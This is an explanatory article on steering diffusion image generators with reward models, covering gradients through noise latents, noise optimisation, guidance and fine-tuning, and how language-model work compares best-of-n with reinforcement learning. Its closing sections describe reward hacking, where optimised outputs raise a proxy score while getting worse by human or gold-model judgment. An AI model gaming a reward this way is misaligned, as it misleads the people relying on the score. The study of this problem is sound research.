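# Reward gradients through continuous latents: choosing between search and training for image generators

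## How a diffusion model makes an image, and where a reward can act on it

A diffusion model is a neural network that starts from random noise and removes the noise step by step until an image remains. Many text-to-image generators work this way, including the openly released Stable Diffusion family. These models are trained to imitate the pictures in their training set, but their output still includes extra limbs, miscounted objects and dull compositions. Researchers therefore score the output with a reward model, a network that has usually learned from people's choices between images, and use the score to get better pictures. They can search for a high-scoring image each time they generate one, or train the generator once so that its images score well without a search.

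Researchers have compared these two options at length for language models. The comparison is more complicated for image generators because they turn noise into a picture through a continuous computation, and researchers can use calculus to work out how a small change at any point in it would alter the score.

### The denoising chain

Training relies on a fixed recipe for corrupting images. Take a clean image x₀, draw Gaussian noise ε of the same shape, and mix the two:

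x_t = √α_t · x₀ + √(1 − α_t) · ε

The number α_t falls from almost 1 to almost 0 as the time index t rises from 0 to T, so x_T is practically pure noise. The network learns to predict ε from x_t and t by minimizing the squared error. Generation then runs the corruption backwards. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (Lai, Song and colleagues, 2025) describes the aim as a process that turns noise into data while passing through the same intermediate distributions.

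To make an image, one draws the initial noise z ~ N(0, I), an array whose entries are independent draws from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1. One sets x_T = z and applies a denoising step again and again. Song, Meng and Ermon (2020), in *Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, write that step as a sum of three terms:

x_{t−1} = √α_{t−1} · x̂₀ + √(1 − α_{t−1} − σ_t²) · ε̂ + σ_t · ε_t

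Here ε̂ is the network's prediction of the noise, and x̂₀ is the clean image that this prediction implies. The first term moves towards the predicted image. The second puts back some of the predicted noise, so that x_{t−1} has the noise level the network was trained on at step t−1. The third adds fresh random noise, scaled by σ_t.

An influential early diffusion model used 1,000 such steps, one after another. Song and colleagues estimated that generating 50,000 images of 256 × 256 pixels at that rate would take nearly 1,000 hours on a single graphics card. They also showed that the same trained network can produce good images 10 to 50 times faster by skipping most of the steps. Inference compute is usually measured by the number of function evaluations (NFE), where each pass through the network counts as one. Lecture slides from MIT CSAIL (2026) list 50 sampling steps for Stable Diffusion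 3, a model with 8 billion parameters.

Strictly speaking, Stable Diffusion 3 is a flow-matching model, because its network predicts a velocity (the direction in which to move the noisy array) instead of the noise. *LEAP* (2026) reports that leading text-to-image models increasingly take this form, though it still uses the word "diffusion" for them. The distinction makes little difference to a reward, since both kinds of model turn Gaussian noise into an image through a series of network passes.

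### The latent and its decoder

Running the chain on raw pixels takes a lot of computation, so Rombach, Blattmann and colleagues (2021), in *High-Resolution Image Synthesis with Latent Diffusion Models*, moved it into a smaller space. They first trained a pair of networks, together called an autoencoder. The encoder compresses an image into an array of numbers, called the latent, and the decoder turns the latent back into pixels. The diffusion model then learns to generate latents, and the decoder runs once at the end to produce the image. A text encoder processes the prompt, and the denoising network takes its output as input at every step.

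In the first version of Stable Diffusion, the encoder shrinks an image's height and width by a factor of 8 and outputs 4 channels, according to DeepInfra's *Stable Diffusion v1-4*, a copy of the developers' model card. A 512 × 512 colour image holds 786,432 numbers, while its 4 × 64 × 64 latent holds 16,384, or 48 times fewer. The initial noise z has the same shape as the latent, so anyone who wants to improve an image by changing its noise has 16,384 numbers to adjust.

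Some newer designs use a more complex decoder. *PiD* (2026), for example, replaces the one-pass decoder with a second diffusion process that generates high-resolution pixels directly. This adds denoising steps between the latent and anything a reward model can score.

### Where the randomness enters

Setting σ_t = 0 removes the fresh noise from every step, so each step is deterministic and the image depends only on the prompt and the initial noise (*Inverting the Generation Process of Denoising Diffusion Implicit Models*, 2026). This is called ODE sampling because, with many small steps, the procedure approaches the solution of an ordinary differential equation (ODE). If σ_t is above zero, the procedure approximates a stochastic differential equation (SDE), and the image also depends on the noise added during sampling.

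The ODE and SDE samplers use the same network. They would also produce the same distribution of images if the network were perfect and the steps infinitely small, according to *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026). They differ in the number of random inputs. Tang, Peng and colleagues (2024), in *Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization*, count d numbers for ODE sampling and about T·d for SDE sampling, where d is the size of the latent and T is the number of steps. For Stable Diffusion at 50 steps, that is 16,384 numbers for ODE sampling and roughly 820,000 for SDE sampling.

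In ODE sampling, z strongly influences the content of the image. Song and colleagues started from the same z, varied the number of steps, and got images with similar high-level features. With SDE sampling, this consistency disappeared.

We can treat all the denoising steps and the decoder as one function, image = G(z, prompt), called the noise-to-image map. Here z is the initial noise and, under SDE sampling, also the noise added at each step.

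One evaluation of G takes dozens of network passes with an ordinary model, but only one with a one-step generator. Developers usually build one-step generators by distillation, training a student network to reproduce in one step what a slower teacher does in many. *ReNO* (Eyring, Karthik and colleagues, 2024) describes several: SD-Turbo, distilled from Stable Diffusion 2.1; SDXL-Turbo, distilled from the larger SDXL; PixArt-α DMD; and HyperSDXL, whose training already included a reward. Distillation is no longer the only option. *Depth as Time in One-Step Generative Models* (2026) also lists methods that train few-step generators from scratch.

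### What the reward models measure

Four reward models recur in research on image generators. All four build on large pretrained networks that relate images to text. Three of them use a version of CLIP, which maps images and captions to vectors in a shared space so that matching pairs lie close together.

The simplest is the LAION aesthetic predictor. Schuhmann (2022), in *LAION-Aesthetics*, fitted a linear model on top of CLIP's image vectors to predict how people would rate their liking of an image from 1 to 10. The ratings covered AI-generated pictures, logos and 250,000 photographs from an online photo contest. The predictor never receives the prompt, so it doesn't lower an image's score for failing to match it. The predictor also shaped the generator of the running example, because the developers of Stable Diffusion's first version trained on images it had graded 5 or higher.

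To build ImageReward, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2023) hired annotators to rank images made from the same prompt, which gave 136,892 comparisons over 8,878 prompts. They started from BLIP, another image-and-text network, and trained it with the loss −log σ(f(better) − f(worse)), where f is the score and σ the logistic function. Only differences between scores enter this loss, so zero has no special meaning. A 1-point lead means a predicted 73% chance that a person prefers the higher-scoring image. Average scores on real users' prompts ran from −1.24 for the weakest of six generators to 0.26 for the strongest, with Stable Diffusion 1.4 at 0.13.

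PickScore is a version of CLIP fine-tuned on 583,747 choices by people who wanted the images for themselves. Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023) collected these choices for *Pick-a-Pic* with a web app that showed users two images for their own prompt and recorded which one they kept. Here too, the gap between two scores converts into a probability of preference. On unseen choices, PickScore was right 70.5% of the time, against 68.0% for human judges and 56.8% for random guessing. The judges were friends and colleagues of the researchers and did not know what the original user had in mind, so the paper's "superhuman" label is less impressive than it sounds.

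For *Human Preference Score v2* (2023), Wu, Hao and colleagues paid 57 contractors for 798,090 choices between images from nine generators and real photographs, then fine-tuned CLIP on the training portion. The resulting score, HPSv2, is 100 times the similarity between the prompt's vector and the image's vector. Stable Diffusion 1.4 averages about 27. All the generators in their benchmark score between roughly 23 and 28, so a gain of one point is large. HPSv2 is still used despite a successor, *HPSv3* (2025). For example, it is the main reward in *Direct Trajectory Optimization for Inference-Time Alignment of Text-to-Image Diffusion Models* (2026).

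Wu and colleagues tested all four on two sets of human choices, their own and the one from ImageReward.

| Reward model | What its number means | Correct on ImageReward's test pairs | Correct on HPSv2's test pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION aesthetic predictor | Predicted grade, 1 to 10, prompt ignored | 57.4% | 76.8% |
| ImageReward | Relative score; a gap gives a preference probability | 65.1% | 74.0% |
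| PickScore | Relative score; a gap gives a preference probability | 62.9% | 79.8% |
| HPSv2 | Prompt–image similarity × 100 | 65.7% | 83.3% |
| One person against another | | 65.3% | 78.1% |

The 83.3% somewhat overstates HPSv2's accuracy, because its developers tuned the training settings for accuracy on that same test set. The aesthetic predictor beat ImageReward on the second set even though it had no access to the prompt, which suggests that people made many of those choices on looks alone. The low figures in the first column reflect disagreement between people as much as the models' errors, since two annotators agreed only 65.3% of the time. Any method that raises one of these scores is therefore optimizing a rough proxy for human preference.

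### Gradients

Suppose someone wants to raise the score of one image by adjusting its noise, z. The gradient of the score with respect to z is a list of 16,384 numbers, one for each entry of z. Each number is the rate at which the score would change if that entry rose slightly and the others stayed fixed. Changing every entry slightly, in proportion to its number, raises the score more than any other small change of the same length.

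Backpropagation computes the whole list in one sweep. It starts at the score and works backwards through every operation that produced it, multiplying the local rates of change according to the chain rule. This takes about as much computation as a few forward runs, plus memory to store the intermediate results. Measuring the same rates by changing one entry at a time would require generating 16,384 extra images.

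The sweep needs every link to be a smooth operation. The denoising steps, the decoder and the reward models above, which are neural networks, all meet this requirement. Some other scores don't, such as an image's file size after JPEG compression, an example from Tang and colleagues. In a language model, the generator itself has a step that isn't smooth, because it picks discrete tokens and a discrete choice has no gradient to follow.

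The same backward pass can also compute the gradient with respect to the intermediate latent x_t at any step, or with respect to the generator's weights.

### Four places for a reward to act

The least intrusive option is best-of-n, which leaves the generator unchanged, draws n independent images and keeps the one with the highest score. It requires n full generations but uses only the reward's value, so any scoring function works. Kirstain and colleagues varied the noise and the wording around the prompt, kept the image with the highest PickScore, and found that people preferred it to the model's ordinary output 71.4% of the time.

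A reward can also be used to change the noise z. Noise optimisation keeps the weights frozen and repeats the update z ← z + η · ∇_z r(G(z, prompt)), where r is the reward and η a small step size. Each update backpropagates through all of G, which is slow when G contains dozens of steps. Eyring and colleagues cite 10 to 40 minutes per image for earlier methods, and report 20 to 50 seconds with one-step generators. A gradient-free version tries small random changes to z and keeps those that raise the reward.

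Gradient guidance changes the denoising steps instead. At each step the sampler scores the predicted clean image x̂₀ and adds the reward's gradient to the update; *RadAG* (2026) reviews a family of such methods. Gradient-free search can also act during denoising. Feynman–Kac steering, one of the methods in *Diffusion Steering via Adaptive Reward Estimation and Resampling* (2026), runs several chains in parallel, copies the promising ones and drops the rest. Both approaches rely on scores computed before the image is finished. When Xu and colleagues scored the predicted image along a 40-step chain, every candidate scored poorly for the first 15 steps, and good and bad outcomes were clearly distinguishable only after about step 30.

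The last option is to change the weights, so that every later image benefits without extra computation. Reward backpropagation fine-tuning uses the reward gradient to update the weights. Reinforcement learning needs only reward scores, provided it can compute how probable each sample was. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) treats each stochastic denoising step as a separate decision with a Gaussian distribution, whose probability is easy to calculate. Xu and colleagues had thought the language-model recipe was ruled out because a latent diffusion model gives no likelihood for a finished image. Flow-matching models normally sample by ODE and lack this randomness, but *Alleviating Sparse Rewards by Modeling Step-Wise and Long-Term Sampling Effects* (2026) describes how to convert their sampler into an equivalent SDE.

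Where a reward acts does not determine when the computation happens. *Learning Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Few-Step Generative Models* (2026) trains a network to correct the initial noise in a single pass. This is an example of amortisation, because the method changes the noise but does almost all of its computation during training. The time saved can matter in practice, since *HyperAlign* (2026) reports that gradient-based optimisation of a single image takes several minutes or more on large transformer-based generators.

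Language model developers can easily use only two of these places, the finished outputs and the weights, and their comparison of search with training has mostly been between best-of-n and reinforcement learning. In an image generator, a reward can act at all four places, and at three of them its gradient gives a direction to move in. How much of the language-model comparison still applies when search can use that gradient?

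## Checking whether the gradient can reach the generator's input

Backpropagation needs every step from the generator's input to the score, including the reward model, to be differentiable. A single step that isn't blocks the gradient from reaching anything before it. An image generator can therefore fail this requirement as easily as a language model can.

### The chain for an image and for a sentence

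With ODE sampling, the chain from the noise z to the score r consists of T denoising steps, the decoder and the reward model. Each operation has a Jacobian, a table of the rates at which its outputs change with its inputs. By the chain rule, the gradient of the score is the product

∇_z r = ∇r · J_D · J_1 · J_2 · … · J_T

where ∇r is the gradient with respect to the pixels, J_D is the decoder's Jacobian, and J_t is the Jacobian of the step from x_t to x_{t−1}. Nobody writes these tables out, since J_T alone would have 268 million entries. Backpropagation starts with the list ∇r and multiplies it by one Jacobian after another, so it never needs a full table.

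Rounding the decoder's output can still block the gradient. An image file stores each colour value as a whole number from 0 to 255, and rounding has a derivative of zero between its jumps. The reward model therefore has to receive the unrounded output.

A language model computes a probability for every token (a word or word fragment) in its vocabulary and draws one. It then looks up that token's embedding (the vector that represents it) and repeats the process with the token added to the text. A reward model scores the finished text. Drawing a token is not a smooth operation, even though both networks are smooth.

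Suppose the model gives "dog" a probability of 0.6 and "cat" 0.4. It samples by drawing a random number u between 0 and 1 and choosing "dog" if u is below 0.6. If u is 0.3, the result is "dog", and it is still "dog" if the probability rises to 0.61. The score doesn't change, so the derivative is zero. The output changes only if the probability falls below 0.3, and then it jumps to "cat". Because the chain rule multiplies derivatives, the zero from this sampling step makes the whole product zero, and no gradient reaches the steps before it.

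The average score over many draws does change smoothly with the probabilities. If "dog" scores 2 and "cat" scores 1, raising the probability of "dog" from 0.6 to 0.61 raises the average from 1.6 to 1.61. The expected reward of a language model therefore has a gradient, but backpropagating through a single sampled text can't compute it.

### Two gradients of an average

*Monte Carlo Gradient Estimation in Machine Learning* (Mohamed, Rosca and colleagues, 2019) surveys methods for estimating the gradient of an average from random samples. Two of them matter here, and a single Gaussian variable shows how they differ. Let x = μ + σε, where ε comes from a standard normal distribution, and suppose we want to raise the average reward E[f(x)] by adjusting μ.

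The pathwise gradient differentiates along the route from μ through x to the reward. Since x moves one for one with μ,

d/dμ E[f(x)] = E[f′(μ + σε)]

The score-function gradient differentiates the probability density p(x) instead and leaves f alone. The derivative of p equals p times the derivative of log p, which for a Gaussian is (x − μ)/σ². This gives

d/dμ E[f(x)] = E[f(x) · (x − μ)/σ²]

The "score" in "score-function estimator" is the statistical term for the derivative of log p, not the reward score. The estimator moves μ towards the samples that earned high rewards. It needs only the value of f, and it works equally well when x is a discrete token, because the token's log-probability is a smooth function of the weights. The reinforcement-learning algorithms REINFORCE, PPO and GRPO build on it.

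Both estimators are correct on average, but their noise differs. For f(x) = x² with μ = σ = 1, the true gradient is 2, and a one-sample estimate has variance 4 with the pathwise gradient and 30 with the score-function gradient. Subtracting the average reward from f first, a standard correction known as a baseline, reduces the 30 to 18.

The variance gap between the score-function and pathwise estimators tends to widen with dimension. Mohamed and colleagues explain that the score-function estimator multiplies each parameter's term by the whole reward, including parts the parameter doesn't influence. If the reward is a sum of D terms, its variance can grow with D². The known bounds on the pathwise estimator's variance depend on how steep the reward is, not on the number of dimensions.

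Steepness can reverse the ranking, however. For f(x) = cos(5x), again with μ = σ = 1, the pathwise variance is about 12.5 and the score-function variance about 0.5, because the slope ranges from −5 to 5 while the function stays between −1 and 1. The gradient of a reward that fluctuates sharply with the noise can therefore be unreliable. If f jumps, the pathwise formula is wrong even on average.

Diffusion models with a stochastic sampler allow either gradient. Uehara and colleagues list both PPO and direct reward backpropagation as ways to fine-tune them. Improving a single image by changing its noise z is simpler because there is no average to estimate, so backpropagation returns the exact gradient at the current z.

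### What a direction estimated from scores is worth

When the path is closed, a search can still change z at random and compare the scores. As an illustration, suppose the reward is linear, r(z) = g · z, so that its gradient is g everywhere, and let z have d = 16,384 entries, as in Stable Diffusion. We add K random Gaussian perturbations ξ_i to z, one at a time, and record how much each one changes the score. Weighting the perturbations by those changes gives an estimate of g:

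ĝ = (1/K) · Σ (g · ξ_i) ξ_i

The average of ĝ over many repetitions is g, but any single estimate contains a large random part. Hübotter, Thill and colleagues (2026), in *An Educated Guess*, derive its size: the expected squared error is (d + 1)/K times the squared length of g. The squared length of ĝ is therefore about 1 + d/K times that of g, while its component along g stays about right. The cosine of the angle between them is then

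cos(ĝ, g) ≈ 1/√(1 + d/K) = √(K/(K + d))

For K = 32 the cosine is 0.04, so after 33 runs of the generator, a step of fixed length along ĝ gains 4% of what the same step along g would gain. Moving to the best of the 32 perturbations does worse, with a cosine of about 0.016, because it uses the other 31 scores only to reject their perturbations. Reaching a cosine of 0.5 would take about 5,500 perturbations, and reaching 0.9 would take about 70,000. Real rewards aren't linear, but any differentiable reward is close to linear over a small enough step.

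Experiments with real reward models are consistent with this. *RiDEx* (2026) compares steps of equal length from the same state in different directions, using the direction that strengthens the prompt's influence as the reference. On one set of prompts, following the reward's own gradient beat the reference by 1.47 points on HPSv2 and 0.37 on PickScore, while random directions barely changed the scores. Each score also rose more along its own gradient than along the other's. *Manifold-Constrained Initial Noise Optimization for Efficient Generative Model Alignment* (2026) reports that a noise search guided by PickScore failed when an estimate replaced the true gradient.

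Counting dimensions can make random search look worse than it is, though. *Evolution Strategies as a Scalable Alternative to Reinforcement Learning* (2017) argues that the relevant dimension is a problem's intrinsic dimension, roughly the number of directions that affect the result. *Noisy Pairwise-Comparison Random Search for Smooth Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) supports this with language-model fine-tuning experiments in which gradient-free methods needed fewer iterations when the intrinsic dimension was lower, in some cases even though the model had more parameters.

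A low intrinsic dimension makes the wasted movement less harmful, but it doesn't improve the cosine, which is still 0.04 for the linear reward above even though that reward depends on only one direction. For K = 32, ĝ is about 23 times as long as g, and a search can take steps this long if the reward really doesn't depend on the other directions. Methods such as *Gradient-Free Noise Optimization for Reward Alignment in Generative Models* (2026), which repeatedly perturbs the noise and moves it towards the perturbations that scored well, may therefore still work. How they compare with gradient methods at equal compute needs to be tested experimentally.

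### Is the gradient really absent in language models?

Only the step that samples a token blocks the gradient, and researchers have several ways around it, so calling the gradient "absent" is too strong. The difficulty is converting the result back into real tokens.

The Gumbel-softmax method replaces the draw with a smooth approximation, and *Emergence of Language with Multi-agent Games* (2017) sets out the steps. For each token k with probability p_k, draw a uniform random number u_k and compute g_k = −log(−log u_k). Then give the token the weight

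y_k = exp((log p_k + g_k)/τ) / Σ_j exp((log p_j + g_j)/τ)

Choosing the token with the largest log p_k + g_k would be an exact draw from the original probabilities. The formula replaces that choice with weights that add up to 1, and the temperature τ controls how evenly they are spread. If three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and get equal g_k, their weights are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 at τ = 1, but 0.999, 0.001 and almost 0 at τ = 0.1. The network then receives the weighted mixture of the three embeddings. All the randomness comes from u, as it does from z for an image, so a pathwise gradient exists.

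The drawback is that a blend of "dog" and "cat" is not a word. *Neural Machine Translation with Gumbel-Greedy Decoding* (2017) calls the resulting discrepancy a mixing error and warns that it can propagate from one word to the next. A mixture's high score may also disappear when each position is reduced to one token. Lowering τ reduces the discrepancy but makes the gradient more erratic, because the formula gets closer to the original jump.

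Some applications don't need discrete tokens. *Estimating and Orthogonalizing Unknown Pre-training Gradients for Continual Fine-tuning* (2026) uses Gumbel-softmax to have a language model generate substitutes for its lost training data. The loss compares the internal representations of two models, so soft tokens are enough.

A variant called straight-through uses a real token in the forward pass and the soft weights only in the backward pass. The reward model then receives real text, but the gradient is biased because it belongs to a slightly different function from the one that was scored. Real tokens can also hurt a model trained to pass on richer information. *The Weight of Silence* (2026) describes a chess model that had learned to pass its hidden states (the network's internal vectors) from one reasoning step to the next. When it was switched to passing sampled tokens, its share of legal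 moves started at 44%, down from 48%.

Plug and Play Language Models (PPLM), a 2019 method from Dathathri and colleagues, applies the gradient to hidden states. Before each token, a small classifier estimates from the hidden states whether the text has a desired property, such as a positive tone. PPLM backpropagates this estimate into the stored activations of the earlier tokens, shifts those activations in a few small steps, and draws the next token from the resulting probabilities. This is a true gradient, but it can't pass through a token that the model has already drawn, so PPLM can't use the score of the finished text to correct an early word.

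AutoPrompt, which Shin and colleagues introduced in 2020, uses gradients to search for a prompt that makes a frozen language model give the right answers. The prompt is an input, so backpropagation reaches its embeddings without passing through a sampling step. For every token in the vocabulary, AutoPrompt estimates the benefit of swapping it in by taking the dot product of the gradient and the change in embedding. Embeddings lie far apart, so an estimate based on the gradient at one may not hold at another. AutoPrompt therefore tests the most promising candidates with forward passes, which need no gradient, and keeps the best.

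Some newer language models reason in continuous vectors instead of written words, which should let a reward gradient pass through the reasoning. Most recent work on them still relies on score-function gradients or selection, often because a later step blocks the gradient. LatentSeek, as *GradCuit* (2026) describes it, adjusts latent vectors but decodes them into tokens before computing the reward, so it needs a score-function gradient to update the vectors. *Thinking on the Fly* (2025) rewards the model's confidence in its own output and treats that reward as non-differentiable. *Latent Thinking Optimization* (2025) trains a classifier to score latent thoughts, but uses it to select among sampled chains of thought, not to improve one by gradient. Reinforcement learning faces a further difficulty because continuous thoughts are deterministic unless something adds noise. *LLMs are Single-threaded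 Reasoners* (2025) proposes adding noise with Gumbel-softmax because it gives each soft token a well-defined probability density, and *SofT-GRPO* (2025) and *LEPO* (2026) also use it. In LEPO, the model still samples its final answer as ordinary tokens.

### Continuous against discrete, not image against text

These obstacles come from generating discrete tokens rather than from language itself. The first version of DALL·E (2021) built an image by drawing about a thousand discrete tokens from a fixed codebook, one after another. The gradient path in such a generator breaks where each token is drawn, as it does when a model generates a sentence. Using a diffusion model doesn't guarantee an unbroken path, since Uehara and colleagues note that these models can also operate on discrete spaces. A text generator that denoised continuous vectors would have a usable gradient up to the point where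 it rounded them to words.

Restricted access can also block the gradient. Many commercial services return a finished image but don't expose the noise or the weights, so users can't compute the gradient even if the generator is differentiable. They can't use most gradient-free search methods either. The methods in *Trust-Region Noise Search for Black-Box Alignment of Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) need only reward values, but all except plain random sampling work by perturbing the noise z, so the user must be able to set it. Being able to choose a seed isn't enough, because neighbouring seeds produce unrelated noise, which leaves only best-of-n.

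Reward models can also block the gradient, and this may become more common as developers build them from vision-language models, which take in images and write text. If such a model writes out its reasoning before grading an image, it samples tokens, and the gradient stops there. *Rethinking Visual Reasoning in Text-to-Image Reward Modeling* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes an alternative that avoids sampling. The reward is a continuous number, the model's probability of answering "Yes" when asked whether this is a good image of the prompt.

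Used this way without further training, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got 89.4% right on tests of visual understanding, against 76.5% for HPSv3, a fine-tuned version of the same model. But it agreed with human preferences on only 56.6% of ImageReward's test pairs, against 66.8% for HPSv3. In a separate test, Su and colleagues trained a smaller model's "Yes" probability on human preferences. It scored about 2 percentage points lower than a conventional scoring layer but kept more of the model's visual understanding.

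### When only the reward blocks the path

Often the generator is differentiable but the reward is not, as with JPEG file size or a reward model behind an online service that returns only a number. Tang and colleagues compared three ways to optimise the noise in this situation.

The simplest method treats the generator and reward together as a black box and estimates the whole gradient from random changes to z. But the generator's part of the chain rule can be computed exactly, so the Hybrid-1 method estimates only the reward's gradient. It adds random noise to the finished image, measures how the score changes, and backpropagates this estimate through the generator. The weakness is that the reward model did not learn to judge images with added noise.

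Hybrid-2 avoids this by making the changes in z, so that the reward only ever scores images that the generator has produced. Writing G(z) for the generator with its prompt held fixed, one update goes as follows:

1. Generate the image x = G(z) and score it.
2. Generate q variants x_i = G(z + μξ_i), where ξ_i is random Gaussian noise and μ a small number, and score them.
3. Compute Ĥ = (1/q) · Σ (r(x_i) − r(x)) (x_i − x), which points from x towards the variants that scored better.
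4. Hold Ĥ constant and backpropagate it through G, which gives a direction for changing z.

For small μ, the average of Ĥ is μ² · J · Jᵀ · ∇r, where J is the generator's Jacobian and ∇r is written as a column. Tang and colleagues state that this average is proportional to the reward's gradient, but that is true for every reward only if J stretches all image directions equally. The resulting update still points toward higher reward on average, but it favours changes to the noise that alter the image a lot. This may partly explain why it works with so few samples, since it damps random movement that would barely change the image.

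The tests used Stable Diffusion 1.5 with two rewards, JPEG compressibility and the LAION aesthetic predictor with its gradient withheld. The black-box method used 16 samples, Hybrid-1 eight and Hybrid-2 four, which equalised the time per step. Hybrid-2 improved fastest and reached the highest final score on both rewards, while the black-box method was the slowest. Hybrid-1 did poorly on the aesthetic reward, as one would expect when the predictor has to score noisy images. Optimising with the predictor's true gradient, where available, took far fewer steps than with any of the estimates.

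Other fields combine exact and estimated gradients in the same way. *EGG* (2019), a toolkit for training neural networks to communicate in discrete symbols, can train the receiver by backpropagation and the sender by REINFORCE. Hübotter and colleagues discuss doing this within a single network, by perturbing a layer's outputs instead of its weights and using the exact derivative for the rest. For a layer with q inputs, this can reduce the variance by a factor of q, because the layer has q times as many weights as outputs. It therefore helps to estimate the gradient at a point in the chain with few values. The finished image is a poor choice because it holds far more numbers than the initial noise.

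*Unified Control for Inference-Time Guidance of Denoising Diffusion Models* (Goyal, Singh and Jamali-Rad, 2025) reports a less favourable result. Its method combines sampling several candidates with gradient guidance, and for JPEG compressibility it had to estimate the gradient from scores. This raised the reward to 3.22 times that of the unguided model but took 239 times as long as unguided generation. A search that only sampled and selected, with 40 candidates, achieved the same reward and took 46 times as long as unguided generation. Goyal and colleagues attribute the result to the high dimensionality of image space and recommend sampling for such rewards. Hybrid-2 might do better because it perturbs the noise, but Tang and colleagues compared it only with other gradient estimates, not with best-of-n.

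## What the language-model comparison found, and what it assumed

Language-model researchers have compared best-of-n with reinforcement learning since at least 2020. They usually ask how much reward each method gains for a given change in the model's output.

### Equal rewards at different distances

In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues trained language models to summarise Reddit posts. They asked people to choose the better summary from each pair and trained a reward model on the choices. They then used PPO or best-of-n sampling, with n up to 2,048, to produce summaries that the reward model scored higher.

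The comparison used the KL divergence to measure how far each method had moved from the original model. Let p(y) be the probability that the original model produces output y, and q(y) the probability after optimisation. The KL divergence is the average of ln(q(y)/p(y)) over outputs drawn from q, measured in nats. It is zero if nothing has changed. If q keeps only a tenth of the original outputs (by probability) in their old proportions, each becomes ten times as likely, and the KL divergence is ln 10, or about 2.3 nats.

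When the two methods' summaries had equal average reward, people judged them to be of similar quality, but the PPO model had moved farther from the original model. This result appears in an appendix without the supporting data, so it is weak evidence on its own. Training also took a lot of compute, about 320 GPU-days for the larger model.

Stiennon and colleagues also found that a little PPO improved the summaries, but with more, people's preference for them fell well below what the reward model predicted. Eventually, the reward model's scores became negatively correlated with human judgment. This is reward hacking, in which the score rises while the output gets worse by the standard the score was meant to measure. One of the PPO models in this test had moved 250 nats from its starting point.

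### A gold model in place of people

Tracing the decline in detail would take many human judgments, so Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters instead. They had this "gold" model label 100,000 pairs of responses and used 90,000 of the labels to train proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters. They then optimised a language model against each proxy and recorded the gold score during optimisation.

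With d = √KL, two curves fit the gain R in gold score:

best-of-n: R(d) = d · (α − β · d)

reinforcement learning: R(d) = d · (α − β · ln d)

The constants α and β depend on the method and the proxy. Roughly, α captures the early gain and β the later damage. β was smaller for larger proxies. Gao and colleagues chose the form of the best-of-n curve using data up to n = 1,000, and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000.

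Both curves rise, peak and fall. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and vanishes at d = α/β, where the KL is four times its value at the peak. For reinforcement learning, the gain vanishes at about 7.4 times the peak's KL, so the decline is more gradual relative to the KL at the peak.

Reinforcement learning also increased KL much faster than best-of-n did. The KL of best-of-n grows with the logarithm of n, while the KL of PPO without a penalty grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps. At the same KL, PPO achieved less improvement and less reward hacking.

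Gao and colleagues advise against using KL to compare methods, because a change unrelated to the reward adds KL without affecting the proxy or gold score. Their KL results therefore don't show that best-of-n is the better method. When they plotted the gold score against the proxy score, best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked much more alike, and reinforcement learning reached a higher peak gold score. Adding a KL penalty to PPO did not improve the gold score at a given KL. It worked like stopping early, though they warn that this result may depend on the training settings.

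One of their examples shows errors that the averages hide. For the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?", best-of-10 with a small proxy returned "A sponge". Best-of-100 returned a description of a tornado, which the proxy scored 0.90, against 0.23 for the sponge. The gold model scored the tornado −0.34 and the sponge 0.48. With 30,000 samples, the top answer was a pothole. The gold model scored it 0.55, higher than the sponge, which is the correct answer, so the gold model is also an imperfect substitute for people.

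*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve extends beyond PPO to methods that train directly on preference data, without a separate reward model.

### Why the number of samples limits best-of-n

The KL of best-of-n follows from n alone. Give each output a rank u, the share of the original model's outputs that score lower. For a single draw, u is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of n draws ranks below u only if all n do, which has probability uⁿ, so its density is n·uⁿ⁻¹. Because the selection depends only on the score, this density is also the ratio q/p for an output of rank u. The average of its logarithm is

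KL = ∫₀¹ n·uⁿ⁻¹ · [ln n + (n − 1)·ln u] du = ln n − (n − 1)/n

where the last step uses the fact that ln u averages −1/n under this density.

The derivation assumes that no two outputs tie. Earlier work, including the two studies above, used the formula as if it were always exact. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy*, proved that in general it is only an upper bound:

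KL ≤ ln n − (n − 1)/n

Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs, one better than the other. As n grows, best-of-n soon returns the better one almost every time, so the true KL levels off at ln 2, or 0.69 nats. The formula gives 5.9 nats at n = 1,000 and keeps growing. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (Mroueh, 2024) extended the bound to continuous outputs, including images from diffusion models. Two random images almost never get exactly the same score from a neural reward model, so the formula is practically exact for them.

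The ratio n·uⁿ⁻¹ never exceeds n, so best-of-n can't make any output more than n times as likely as it was under the original model. Reaching a KL divergence of K nats from that model takes about e^(K+1) samples, so each additional nat multiplies the number of samples by about 2.7. Ten nats take about 60,000 samples, 20 nats take about 1.3 billion, and the summariser's 250 nats would take about 10¹⁰⁹.

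Measuring success by win rate against the original model makes the limit less visible. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n beats a fresh draw from that model at most n/(n + 1) of the time, because the fresh draw is as likely as any of the n samples to be the best of all n + 1. Best-of-99 can already win 99% of these comparisons, so a stronger method can add little to the win rate even if it raises the score much further.

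### The usual conclusion and its later refinements

The usual conclusion is that best-of-n search is simple and shifts the output distribution only a little, but needs n generations for every output. Training takes more compute at the start, but it can shift the distribution much farther and then needs only one generation per output. If training takes as much compute as C generations, it uses less compute in total than best-of-n after C/(n − 1) outputs. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a review, adds that best-of-n can worsen reward hacking when the reward model is flawed.

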